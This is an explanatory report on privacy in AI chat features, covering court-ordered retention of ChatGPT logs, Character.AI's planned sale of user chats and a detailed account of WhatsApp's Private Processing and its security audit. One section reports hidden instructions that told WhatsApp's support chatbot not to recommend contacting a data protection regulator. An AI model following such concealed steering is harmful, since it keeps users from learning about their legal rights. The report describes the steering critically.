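In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of its logs, and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said that it would. Wang then ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs,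 US judge affirms*, reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound. The publishers could still examine the logs it had already saved, and it had to go on keeping chats from accounts that the Times singled out, according to Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case*.

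The Times first asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, as The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI later argued that 99.99% of the requested chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats out of the 20 million. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million anyway because the logs would be de-identified and a protective order covered the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

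Stein upheld that decision too, in January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Wang had rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant conversations itself, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* explains. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

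Giving de-identified logs to the other side's lawyers under a protective order is much less harmful than leaking them. But people describe their illnesses, jobs and families to chatbots, and those details can identify them even without a name. The users also had no say in the lawsuit. The same order to WhatsApp would preserve only the ciphertext of personal messages.

### Chats for sale

Character.AI's customers hold long conversations with invented characters, sometimes over months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and scheduled an auction of its platform, including the chats, for 1 December.

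The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). According to a press release from California's attorney general, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the sale would include chat histories, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

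The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the only bidder known before the auction had existed for one day when the company chose it.

Users had confided in one company under its policy, and neither they nor the company could be sure what a later owner would do. A buyer of WhatsApp's message servers would get plenty of metadata but no archive of readable personal chats.

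### Which WhatsApp chats Meta can read

Meta AI appears in the same app as people's private conversations, but messages sent to it don't have the same protection. BGR's *I Don't Want Meta AI In WhatsApp* quotes WhatsApp's explanation that "AIs can read what is sent to them", while personal messages stay end-to-end encrypted. Users can reach the assistant through the search bar, in a separate chat, or by mentioning it in a conversation with other people.

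| What the user does | Can Meta read the text? |
|---|---|
| Writes to a friend or a group | No |
| Asks Meta AI a question in an ordinary AI chat | Yes |
| Mentions Meta AI in a group | Yes, that message and direct replies to it |
| Asks for a summary of unread messages | Not by design, because the feature uses Private Processing |
| Opens an Incognito Chat with Meta AI | Not by design, because the feature uses Private Processing |

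In March 2025, Knodel and colleagues found that Meta could train on questions sent to Meta AI from WhatsApp and keep them for as long as it needed them, and that users could not opt out. According to Webwise, the assistant's opening notice advises people not to share sensitive information with it. WhatsApp says that users who link their account to Facebook or Instagram can also have Meta AI personalise its answers using what they have shared there.

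Incognito Chat, which WhatsApp announced in May 2026, gives people a more private way to ask about such subjects. Its messages disappear, and WhatsApp does not save the conversation by default. Stuff (2026) was less enthusiastic about Side Chat, a planned feature that would help with any chat, including personal ones if the user allows it. Kunal Shah, WhatsApp's chief executive, said in November that the company would use AI to save people time while keeping personal messages and calls end-to-end encrypted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026).

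Having several kinds of chat in one app helps explain why rumours spread. A chain letter that went round German WhatsApp groups in June 2026 warned that Meta AI would soon read every private chat unless group administrators changed a privacy setting by Saturday. ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) called the claim nonsense but noted that the setting exists. News outlets in Argentina debunked a similar message, according to Particle.news' *WhatsApp Refutes Viral Claim on Meta AI Reading Chats*. Although Meta AI is available in the app, it receives content from a group only when a member sends it, and the other members can't always prevent that.

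### Why private messages can't train a shared model

Knodel and colleagues ask when an AI feature is compatible with end-to-end encryption, and their answer depends on a few definitions. A third party is anyone other than a message's sender and intended recipients, including the company that runs the app. Protected content is whatever the provider says or implies is end-to-end encrypted, and anything derived from it. A shared model is one that people outside the conversation can also use or help train.

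By these definitions, Meta is not a third party when Amina asks Meta AI about the weather, because she addressed the question to Meta's assistant. The conflict begins when a message she wrote to Ben is used to train a model that other people use. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the data, so the model and every answer it gives a stranger are derived partly from her message. Models also sometimes repeat passages from their training data almost word for word, and researchers have shown that people can extract such passages deliberately.

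A company might reply that it can limit how much any single message affects the model. Differential privacy, the best-known method, adds carefully measured randomness to the training. It puts a number, ε, on the influence that remains. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of messages that differ in one message, then for every set *S* of possible models:

```
P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)
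```

With ε = 1, adding Amina's message can make a particular result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Only ε = 0 removes her influence completely, but then no message can affect the result, so the company gains nothing from using them. Other methods have the same problem. For example, training on each phone and combining the results keeps the raw messages on the phones, but the combined model still depends on them.

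The argument is strongest as a claim about what end-to-end encryption promises. A shared model trained with a very small ε might never reveal anything useful about Amina, but the provider would still have used her message for something other than delivering it to Ben. In March 2025, the major platforms still kept end-to-end encrypted messages out of AI training, but Knodel and colleagues warned that a shortage of human writing could tempt companies to change this.

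### When a provider may process them

Using a model to answer a question is less of a problem than training one, because the text need not leave a lasting trace. Knodel and colleagues recommend running the model on the user's device wherever possible. If it has to run elsewhere, they say that no third party must be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and that the provider must use it only to fulfil that user's request.

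An ordinary cloud assistant fails the first condition because its server decrypts the text. A trusted execution environment is much better, but the authors argue that it fails too, because an attacker who defeated the hardware could get the text without breaking the encryption. They therefore say providers should not call such features end-to-end encrypted.

The paper sorts services into five categories, from strict end-to-end encryption to none. It puts WhatsApp and Signal in the second because both have small exceptions that users can turn off, such as WhatsApp's ordinary backups. Adding an optional assistant that runs in a trusted execution environment would move the whole app down to the third category, alongside Zoom, where users have to turn end-to-end encryption on. That seems harsh on people who never use the assistant, because their own phones send it nothing. It is easier to justify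 in group chats, where another member's phone can send the group's messages to the assistant.

"How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI" says that a provider should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. An exception in a footnote or the terms of service isn't enough. The paper criticises the notice that WhatsApp showed new Meta AI users in late 2024, which said "personal messages" were never sent to Meta. A user could reasonably think that a question to Meta AI in a group was a personal message. The paper recommends that WhatsApp state plainly that the messages in the conversation go to Meta. American regulators have enforced similar standards before. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption in 2020 without providing it on all calls, and had to promise the Federal Trade Commission that it would stop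 making such claims.

AI features should stay off until a user chooses them. Providers should ask separately about using the assistant and about training on what people send it, and ask again from time to time. Withdrawing consent to training doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Knodel and colleagues admit that few people read privacy notices, which makes the default especially important. Defaults can also change quickly. Apple released its AI features turned off in iOS 18.1, and they were on by default by iOS 18.3.

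The paper argues that a built-in AI button matters even though Carla can already paste any chat into ChatGPT, because pasting is one person's deliberate act and breaks no promise by the messaging company. A button makes the same disclosure routine, and the company encouraging people to press it is the one that promised not to read their messages. The result of a single request may be the same for Amina either way, but with the button more people make such requests, and the messaging company has made it easy for them.

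### One person's consent, everybody's messages

When Carla asks for her summary, she can agree to share her own messages, but the other members wrote most of the text. The law generally doesn't let one adult consent for another without authority to represent them. Knodel and colleagues list group consent among the things a provider must consider, but don't say how to obtain it.

Larger groups make the problem much worse. Suppose each of the other 99 people in Amina's group has a 1% chance of giving her message to an ordinary cloud assistant, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. If each person's chance is 5%, the chance that none of them does falls to 0.6%. Real people don't decide independently, but Amina's own careful settings can't protect her for long.

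None of the obvious rules for letting an assistant read a group chat works well. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block a useful feature, and in a group of 1,024 somebody would probably never answer. An administrator could decide for the group, but the members didn't necessarily join on those terms. The assistant could leave out messages from people who object, but its summaries would then be incomplete.

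Mentioning Meta AI in a group sends Meta less than a full summary would, but it is still easy to miss which messages the company receives. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* explains that if a friend asks Meta AI a question in a chat, everyone there can see the exchange, but it is not end-to-end encrypted and Meta can use it for training. If Carla quotes Amina's test result in her question, Meta receives the result. If Amina then replies directly to Carla's question, Meta receives her reply too.

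Advanced Chat Privacy, the setting that the chain letter mentioned, gives people some control over this. It blocks the export of a chat, stops phones from automatically saving its photos and videos, and disables AI tools in the conversation. Because the setting applies to the whole chat, it also restricts what other members can do, which suits the problem better than a personal preference. But it is off by default, and users have to turn it on for each chat. A group that never thinks about AI therefore gets no restriction, which is the opposite of what Knodel and colleagues recommend for assistants in encrypted apps.

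Advanced Chat Privacy also cannot stop a determined member from copying messages by hand into any assistant. It helps prevent sharing that is accidental or merely convenient, which is probably the more common danger in a friendly group.

### Who instructs the assistant

An assistant also decides what to tell people, and its provider can influence this with instructions that users don't see. In October 2026 Dan Saltman, whose company Redact sells tools for deleting personal data, found such instructions in WhatsApp's help pages. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. Browsers received the text but didn't display it.

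Most of the blocks were harmless, but two dealt with people's legal rights. One was for users who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It told the chatbot to explain the waiting period before automatic deletion, which can last a year in the United States, and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other applied when a user mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit. It barred the chatbot from discussing privacy laws, even if the user brought them up, and told it to suggest a qualified legal professional instead.

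WhatsApp said the instructions were for its customer support chatbot, so they were not evidence about Meta AI in people's chats. It said a bug had made them appear in its help pages. They were still there on 15 October and gone by the 18th. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to focus on advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice" (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*).

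That is a sensible reason for a chatbot not to interpret the law or predict who would win a case. It doesn't explain why the chatbot should avoid mentioning a regulator, since WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users they can complain to one. Saved copies of the pages confirm the wording, though they don't show how the chatbot answered real users. WhatsApp's explanation covers only how the text became visible. Fixing the bug removed the instructions from the public pages, but users can't tell from those pages whether the chatbot still follows them.

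## How WhatsApp's Private Processing answers an AI request

Carla taps a button to get a summary of her 60 unread messages, and her phone sends them to a Meta data centre. A model there reads them and writes the summary. Meta says its staff can't read the messages, because the model runs inside trusted execution environments and the phone sends no messages until it has checked which software they are running.

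Meta first described Private Processing in April 2025 and gives much more detail in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), whose third version came out on 20 October 2026. Meta wants the system to preserve the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption provides, but acknowledges that it "is backed by different technology which requires different security guarantees". No computer at Meta has a key to a message Amina sends to Ben, but one does have the key when Carla asks for a summary, so her privacy depends on that computer hiding the text from Meta.

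### A virtual machine that its host can't read

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The software that manages them, called a hypervisor, can normally read everything in their memory, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

Private Processing uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with a feature called SEV-SNP. A small security processor inside the chip generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine's memory and never gives it to the hypervisor. If the hypervisor copies that memory, it gets ciphertext. The chip also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each part of the memory, so the hypervisor can't rearrange the data or put back an older copy. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off, in which case Carla doesn't get her summary.

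The language model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine checks a signed report from it, and shuts down if the hardware, software or settings don't match the expected ones. The two then exchange data over an encrypted channel. All of these protections depend on the chips working as advertised, and Meta admits that researchers have repeatedly found ways to bypass the protections in such hardware.

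Carla's request goes to a virtual machine called the orchestrator, which coordinates the work and puts the answer together. Another one, the predictor, runs the model.

### Sending a request without a name

Meta wants to restrict these machines to WhatsApp users and limit how often they use them. But if Carla's phone logged in, anyone who controlled the routing could recognise her and send her request to a machine they had tampered with. Her phone instead gets an anonymous credential, which works like a ticket with no name on it.

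The arithmetic resembles that of WhatsApp's password-protected backups. The phone picks a random number *t* and disguises it with another random number *r*. Meta knows at this point that it is dealing with Carla's account. It applies a secret key *k* to the disguised number, and the phone removes the disguise. As before, *H* turns its input into a suitable number:

```
phone sends:      a = H(t)^r
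Meta returns:     b = a^k
phone computes:   b^(1/r) = H(t)^k
```

When Carla asks for a summary, her phone reveals *t* and proves that it knows *H(t)^k*. Meta can calculate the same value with its own key, so it can tell that it issued the credential. But Meta has never seen *t* before and can't tell who received the credential. Each credential works only a limited number of times.

Meta could cheat by keeping a separate *k* for Carla, which would make her credential recognisable. To prevent this, her phone checks the credential against a public key that it gets from Fastly, an outside company that delivers internet content. Meta signs the file that contains the keys, and the app can check that signature, so Fastly can't substitute its own keys.

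An anonymous credential does little to hide Carla's identity if her request arrives from her home IP address, so Fastly also runs a relay, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Her phone encrypts the request with the public key of Meta's gateway and sends it to the relay, which removes her IP address and passes the request on. The gateway decrypts this outer layer, checks the credential, and picks a machine based on region, cluster and load. It then forwards the inner message, which it cannot decrypt, to that machine to start an encrypted session with the phone.

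| Who can see what | Carla's IP address | Her anonymous credential | The 60 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly's relay | Yes | No | No |
| Meta's gateway | No | Yes | No |
| The chosen virtual machine | No | No | Yes |

Fastly and Meta would have to combine their records to link Carla's address to a request, and even then neither could read her messages. The anonymity applies only to how the request is sent, because the model reads the messages and her friends may well call her by name in them.

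### How the phone checks the machine

Carla's phone is now connected to a computer in Meta's network. The phone needs proof that this is a genuine confidential virtual machine running software the app accepts. The hardware provides the phone with an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The attestation identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

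A single fingerprint of everything would be awkward, because Meta updates the parts at different times. Each layer of the virtual machine checks the next one as it starts:

1. The security processor in the AMD chip measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a small start-up file system.
2. The start-up file system contains the expected fingerprint of the main file system, and compares the two.
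3. If the machine uses a GPU, the virtual machine compares the GPU's signed report with reference values from Nvidia.
4. A program in the main file system, the attestation agent, checks the containers. These are sealed-off packages that hold the services themselves, such as the orchestrator. The agent adds proof of what it found to the attestation.

Suppose an engineer at Meta wants to read people's summaries and adds a line to the orchestrator that copies each message to another server. The container now has a new fingerprint, and the attestation agent finds no outside approval for it. The engineer could change the agent to skip this check, but the agent is part of the main file system, whose fingerprint would no longer match the one in the start-up file system. Changing the start-up file system as well would alter the chip's measurement, and the engineer can't change what the chip signs.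 Carla's phone would detect the unapproved measurement and end the connection before sending any messages.

Carla's phone also has to know that the attestation is new. Otherwise, a dishonest server could save a genuine attestation, switch to other software, and then send the old one. To prevent this, the phone starts the connection with a fresh random number, which the machine has to include in its attestation. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, rated the lack of a freshness guarantee as a high-severity problem.

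A dishonest server might instead ask a real confidential virtual machine for a new statement, pass it on to Carla's phone and supply an encryption key of its own. This is the same kind of man-in-the-middle attack that false identity keys make possible in an ordinary chat. To prevent it, the attestation agent generates a new key pair for each connection and puts a hash of the public key into the report that the chip signs:

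```
bundle         = phone's random number, chip certificates, proofs from the software log
signed report  = measurement, hardware and firmware versions,
                 hash(session public key), hash(bundle)
```

One signature now covers the software, the random number and the key. The private key never leaves the virtual machine, so a server in the middle can pass on a genuine report to Carla's phone but can't complete the matching connection. Engineers call this remote attestation over TLS (RA-TLS), after the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

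According to the white paper, this key pair uses Prime256v1, an elliptic curve of the size that came under suspicion in December 2026. Since the key is new for each connection, an attacker trying to impersonate the machine would have to break it while the phone was still waiting for an answer. That makes the attack harder, but it would not justify keeping the curve if the suspicion turns out to be right.

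The phone can't let Meta's servers decide what counts as a valid attestation, so the app has several reference values built in. They include AMD's root key, lists of AMD signing keys that are no longer valid, the oldest firmware versions it will accept, the required hardware settings, and the public key of the company that keeps the software log. The app uses these to catch a range of tricks:

| What a dishonest server might try | What the phone finds |
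|---|---|
| Run the service on ordinary hardware | No chip signature that leads back to AMD's root key |
| Re-use an old attestation | The wrong random number |
| Use its own key with a genuine attestation | A key that doesn't match the hash in the report |
| Run altered software | No proof from the software log |
| Bring back an old version with a known flaw | An expired proof, or an entry on the list of withdrawn software |
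| Run on a chip with outdated firmware | A version below the app's minimum |
| Answer with a different Private Processing service | A log entry in the wrong category |

Carla's phone connects only to the orchestrator, which must check the predictor in the same way before it passes on her messages. The phone sends its own values for the current time and the minimum firmware versions, and the orchestrator uses the later time and the higher versions from the phone's values and its own. It also accepts only log keys that the phone trusts. An orchestrator with out-of-date settings therefore can't apply a lower standard than Carla's app would.

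The orchestrator also needs a reliable clock to reject expired software, and the host machine might try to set that clock back. AMD's chip provides a counter that the hypervisor can't influence. The virtual machine combines this counter with a signed time fetched from the internet at startup.

None of these checks would help if AMD signed false statements, and Meta's threat model explicitly excludes collusion with hardware vendors. The checks also run in the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, so a dishonest app could copy AI requests just as it could copy ordinary messages.

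### The log of approved software

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Meta could build a version that saves every message, and AMD's chip would measure and sign it like any other version. So the app also requires proof that the software appears in a transparency log outside Meta's control. Cloudflare, which already signs WhatsApp's key directory, keeps this log.

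Before Meta deploys new software, it saves a copy for researchers and sends the software's fingerprint to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the fingerprint to the log with a timestamp and the next sequence number, then returns a signature. The virtual machine has to show this signature to every phone that connects. The engineer in the example could still submit the altered orchestrator as if it were a normal release, but its fingerprint would be on record, and Meta would be expected to give researchers a copy of the altered program.

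Meta sorts what it logs into five types:

| Type | Can outside researchers inspect it? |
|---|---|
| Programs | Yes |
| Lists of withdrawn software | Yes |
| Identities of authorised host machines | Yes |
| AI models | No, only the fingerprint |
| System prompts, the standing instructions to a model | No, only the fingerprint |

The models and prompts contain no program code, so Meta can't use them to hide a routine that sends messages elsewhere. But an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on both. If Meta instructed a model in Private Processing not to recommend a regulator, as it did with WhatsApp's support chatbot, a researcher could see from the log that the prompt had changed, but not what the new prompt was. The log therefore provides good evidence about who can read Carla's messages, but very little about whether she gets a fair summary.

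Access to the programs is also limited. Meta offers them only to "eligible researchers", who may have to wait, typically up to 90 days, if an update includes a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep confidential. Carla's phone will accept the update in the meantime, so the log, like key transparency, deters cheating but does not prevent it.

The software log is also simpler than WhatsApp's key directory. According to a footnote in the white paper, it doesn't use a tree of hashes, so it lacks the directory's proof that nothing has been removed. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest entries, but Carla's phone checks only that Cloudflare signed the software's fingerprint. If Cloudflare signed a fingerprint but left it out of the log, the phone wouldn't detect it. Meta would need Cloudflare's help to cheat this way, which is much better than having to trust Meta alone, but Carla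 would still have to trust Cloudflare without proof.

Approval is temporary. Meta releases a new base system for the virtual machines every week, and the signatures for it expire within weeks. Signatures for AI models last for months because Meta updates the models less regularly. Meta can revoke a mistaken release by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Cloudflare signs each list, and the signature is valid for 24 hours.

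Suppose Meta finds a serious flaw at noon on Monday and includes the faulty version in the next list. A compromised host might keep showing phones the previous list, which doesn't mention that version. But Cloudflare signed the previous list no later than noon on Monday, so phones will reject it from noon on Tuesday. The faulty version can therefore stay in use for at most about a day after Meta decides to withdraw it.

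### What the machine forgets

Once the checks succeed, Carla's phone encrypts her request with a key that only the phone and the selected machine have. According to Meta, the request includes only the messages she wants summarised. The orchestrator decrypts them and sends them to the predictor over another attested connection. It may also send them to models that classify content, and Meta disguises the size of that traffic so that nobody outside can guess the result. The summary returns to her phone encrypted, through either the relay or WhatsApp's chat servers.

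Private Processing is stateless, meaning that its machines keep nothing after answering a request and process each new one without saved data from earlier ones. The orchestrator has no database and doesn't write requests to storage. Models often save some intermediate calculations to speed up the next request, but the predictor turns this off.

Because Private Processing doesn't store a conversation between requests, the phone has to send the whole conversation again with each new question. Suppose Carla asks five questions of 100 words each and gets answers of 200 words. An ordinary chatbot's server stores the conversation, so her phone sends only 500 words in all. With Private Processing, her fifth request alone contains 1,300 words, and the five requests together contain 3,500. A phone can easily send that much text, but the model has to process all of it again, so the main effect is that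 Meta needs more computing time.

The result is a kind of forward secrecy. A thief who breaks into the machine next week won't find Carla's messages or the key to any traffic recorded today. Meta also restarts the virtual machines regularly. If a court issued an order like the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, there would be no archive of requests to preserve. A government might demand new software that saved requests, but phones would accept it only if its fingerprint was in the log.

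The protection doesn't apply while the model is working. During that time, 60 messages are in the machine's memory as plaintext so that its software can read them, and an attacker who has already taken over that software can read them too.

### Logs without messages

Engineers need to know when a computer fails, and they usually find out by logging in or reading its logs. Either method could expose Carla's messages, so Meta has removed remote login from the virtual machines and allows information out only through a few controlled channels.

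The engineers responsible for each service list the kinds of text log lines that contain no user data, and a filter lets only those lines out. The filter is part of the measured software, so nobody can loosen it on a running machine without changing the fingerprint. Logs can leave unfiltered while a virtual machine is starting up. That phase ends once the machine has created its keys, before it receives any requests, and the machine can't return to it.

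Other channels carry numbers, such as processor load, memory use and the number of failed requests. Engineers can also run a small set of diagnostic commands, but Meta limits how often they can use some of them, because even harmless measurements might reveal something about a request if taken often enough. Crash reports leave out parts of the memory record that the tool can't identify, since a program that fails may have user data in unexpected places.

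Human judgement is the filter's weak point, because an engineer may approve a log line that usually contains an error code but occasionally quotes a message. Meta requires reviews of the rules, and researchers who have the program can also examine the filter. This is unusually open for a company's internal logging.

### Why an attacker can't choose Carla

Suppose an attacker has defeated all these protections on one machine out of 1,000. The attacker can now read the requests that reach it, but wants Carla's in particular. Private Processing aims for non-targetability, which means an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system.

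The relay and the anonymous credential make this possible because they keep Meta's gateway from knowing whose request it has when it picks a machine. If every machine is equally likely, Carla's next request has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised one, and the attacker would need to control 500 machines to have an even chance. Breaking into 500 machines is far more expensive than breaking into one, and much harder to hide.

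Carla's risk grows the more she uses the system. If she asks for a summary every day for a year, the chance that at least one request reaches the compromised machine is about 31%, though the attacker would have to keep control of it all year, through restarts and weekly updates. Non-targetability also doesn't protect the strangers whose requests reach the machine before hers. It protects people an attacker has a reason to single out, such as journalists or politicians, more than it protects users as a whole.

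In April 2025 Meta wrote that the relay would keep the company from knowing which user was connecting to which machine. The October 2026 white paper describes a narrower protection. The phone still goes through the relay while the gateway chooses a machine, but for some features the phone then connects directly to that machine through Meta's own network, and Meta may see the user's IP address.

The messages stay encrypted on this direct route, and the gateway has still chosen a machine without knowing who the user is. But Meta gains metadata that may let it tell that someone at Carla's address is using Private Processing, when, and with which machine. An attacker inside the company could also target that machine during her session.

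Meta relies on three other measures in this case. The first machine picks the next ones at random, so an attacker can't know in advance which predictor will get the text. There is a minimum number of machines to choose from, because with only one the choice would be predictable. The app also limits how many times it retries a failed connection. Without that limit, an attacker could block connections to uncompromised machines until Carla's phone reached the compromised one. If the limit were three attempts, her phone would have a 0.3% chance of reaching the compromised machine.

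These measures are sensible, but they depend on numbers that Meta doesn't give in the white paper, such as the size of the smallest pool. Meta also doesn't name the features that connect directly, but it explains that a phone and a machine can use their attested session to agree on keys for other protocols, including one for live audio and video. Calls with an AI would be an obvious use for a direct connection, because a relay adds delay, which people notice more in a call than in a summary.

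### A record that users can export

WhatsApp users can check what their own phone has sent by turning on Private Processing reports, which are off by default. They can later export a file that lists each request with its time, the messages sent to the server and the answer returned. The file also contains the attestation from every machine that handled the text, and Cloudflare's signature.

Most people wouldn't be able to interpret an attestation, but a researcher could take the measurement from Carla's file, find it in Cloudflare's log and examine the matching program. If the measurement wasn't in the log, Carla would hold signed evidence that the system had broken its own rules. Users whose security codes don't match have much less evidence to show anyone else.

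The list of messages is weaker evidence, because the app writes it. An app designed to send extra messages secretly could leave them out of the report. Even without deception, the report omits messages from chats that the user has locked and blanks out those no longer available on the phone. Reports are therefore more likely to expose a bug, such as the app sending 80 messages when the user chose 60, than a deliberate deception.

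### The features that use it

WhatsApp first used Private Processing for tasks that involve a single request. The system already ran message summaries and writing tools when the company announced its private chatbot, according to *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. Writing Help originally suggested ways to reword a draft. In March 2026 WhatsApp began rolling out a version that drafts whole replies from the conversation, as Particle.news' *WhatsApp Rolls Out AI Reply Drafts, In‑Chat Photo Edits* reports. This version requires the phone to send other people's messages as well as its owner's draft.

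Incognito Chat applies the system to a full conversation with Meta AI. Meta announced it on 13 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta planned to release it gradually on WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app over the following months. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* notes that the feature handled only text at that point, so users couldn't upload or create images.

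In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta contrasts Incognito Chat with other companies' incognito modes, where it says the companies can still see people's questions and the answers. The distinction is fair because a service can leave a chat out of a user's history and still read it on the server. But the word "incognito" may suggest more privacy than users get. According to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026), WhatsApp can see that someone has opened an Incognito Chat, but not what they write there.

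Side Chat brings the assistant closest to people's private conversations. It opens a panel beside a chat, where a user can ask Meta AI about the conversation without the others seeing the question. A very small number of Android and iPhone users had it in June 2026, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI*. It was still in testing on 2 July, according to TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026).

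| Feature | What the phone sends | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Message summaries | The messages the user wants summarised | In use before May 2026 |
| Writing Help | A draft or, for suggested replies, part of the chat | In use before May 2026; reply drafts from March 2026 |
| Incognito Chat | The user's questions and the conversation so far | Gradual, from May 2026 |
| Side Chat | The user's question and the context from a chat | Small test from June 2026 |

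With Incognito Chat, Carla mostly reveals her own secrets, by choice. If she uses Side Chat in the patients' group, the context can include Amina's test result. Private Processing is meant to keep the result from Meta, but it doesn't give Amina a say in whether Carla's phone sends it. The group still needs Advanced Chat Privacy for that.

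## How strong the hardware guarantee is

If Carla uses Side Chat in the patients' group, Amina's test result can end up as readable text inside a computer that Meta owns. Meta can't read it as long as the chips, their firmware and the software on that machine all work as designed. The privacy of Amina's ordinary message to Ben doesn't depend on that machine.

### What has to hold

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on Schneier on Security, explains that trusted execution environments separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Carla now has to trust several other companies as well as Meta.

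| What has to hold | Message to Ben | Request to Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics of the encryption | Yes | Yes |
| An honest app and a phone without spyware | Yes | Yes |
| Sound chips and firmware from AMD and Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Server software without exploitable flaws | No | Yes |
| Physical security in Meta's data centres | No | Yes |
| An honest keeper of the outside log | Only for automatic key checks | Yes |
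| A relay that doesn't share its records with Meta | No | Only for anonymity |

The mathematics can fail too, as the suspicion about 256-bit elliptic curves in December 2026 showed. Private Processing also uses elliptic curves, so it shares that risk with end-to-end encryption and has the others as well. Breaking a well-studied cipher takes a discovery that cryptographers have sought for decades, whereas one careless line of server code may be enough to expose a request.

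### Twenty-eight issues in four weeks

Before launching Private Processing, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for such mistakes. According to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), six consultants reviewed the design, infrastructure and code from 3 to 28 February 2025, with access to the source code and running machines. They assumed that the attackers might be Meta engineers with lasting physical access to the servers, which is the right assumption for a system meant to keep out its own operator. The consultants checked Meta's fixes in April and May and delivered their final report on 26 August.

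| What Meta did | All issues | High severity | Medium | Low | For information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired fully | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Repaired partly | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Left open | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that Meta resolved 16 issues and partly addressed another four before the launch. High-severity issues are those that could affect many users and have serious consequences. In four of them, the system relied on something it had not checked.

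The virtual machines read a settings file from their host, but the measurement (a fingerprint of the machine's software) didn't cover that file. Someone who controlled the host could have used the file to load a hostile program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid because the measured software was unchanged. Meta now allows only a fixed set of these settings and restricts the characters they can contain.

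**Unmeasured hardware tables.** A computer's operating system reads tables that describe the hardware when it starts. A virtual machine gets these tables from the hypervisor, the software that the system is supposed to guard against. The tables can contain small programs, and the measurement left them out too. A dishonest hypervisor could have described an invented device and used it to read or change the virtual machine's memory. The auditors confirmed with a harmless test that such a table could write to memory. Meta then installed a new start-up program that compares the tables with an expected fingerprint, and included that fingerprint in the measurement.

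**Unverified patch levels.** AMD fixes security flaws through firmware updates, so the phone requires a minimum firmware version. The phone previously took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in, so an attacker who controlled old firmware could make it report a newer version. AMD also puts the version in the certificate for the chip's signing key, where the firmware can't change it, and the phone now checks that the two versions match.

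Before Meta added the phone's random number to each attestation, a thief who stole one attestation and its matching private key could have impersonated that machine indefinitely. Physical attacks on chips are often unreliable and hard to hide in a working data centre, but the thief would have needed to succeed only once and could have done so anywhere.

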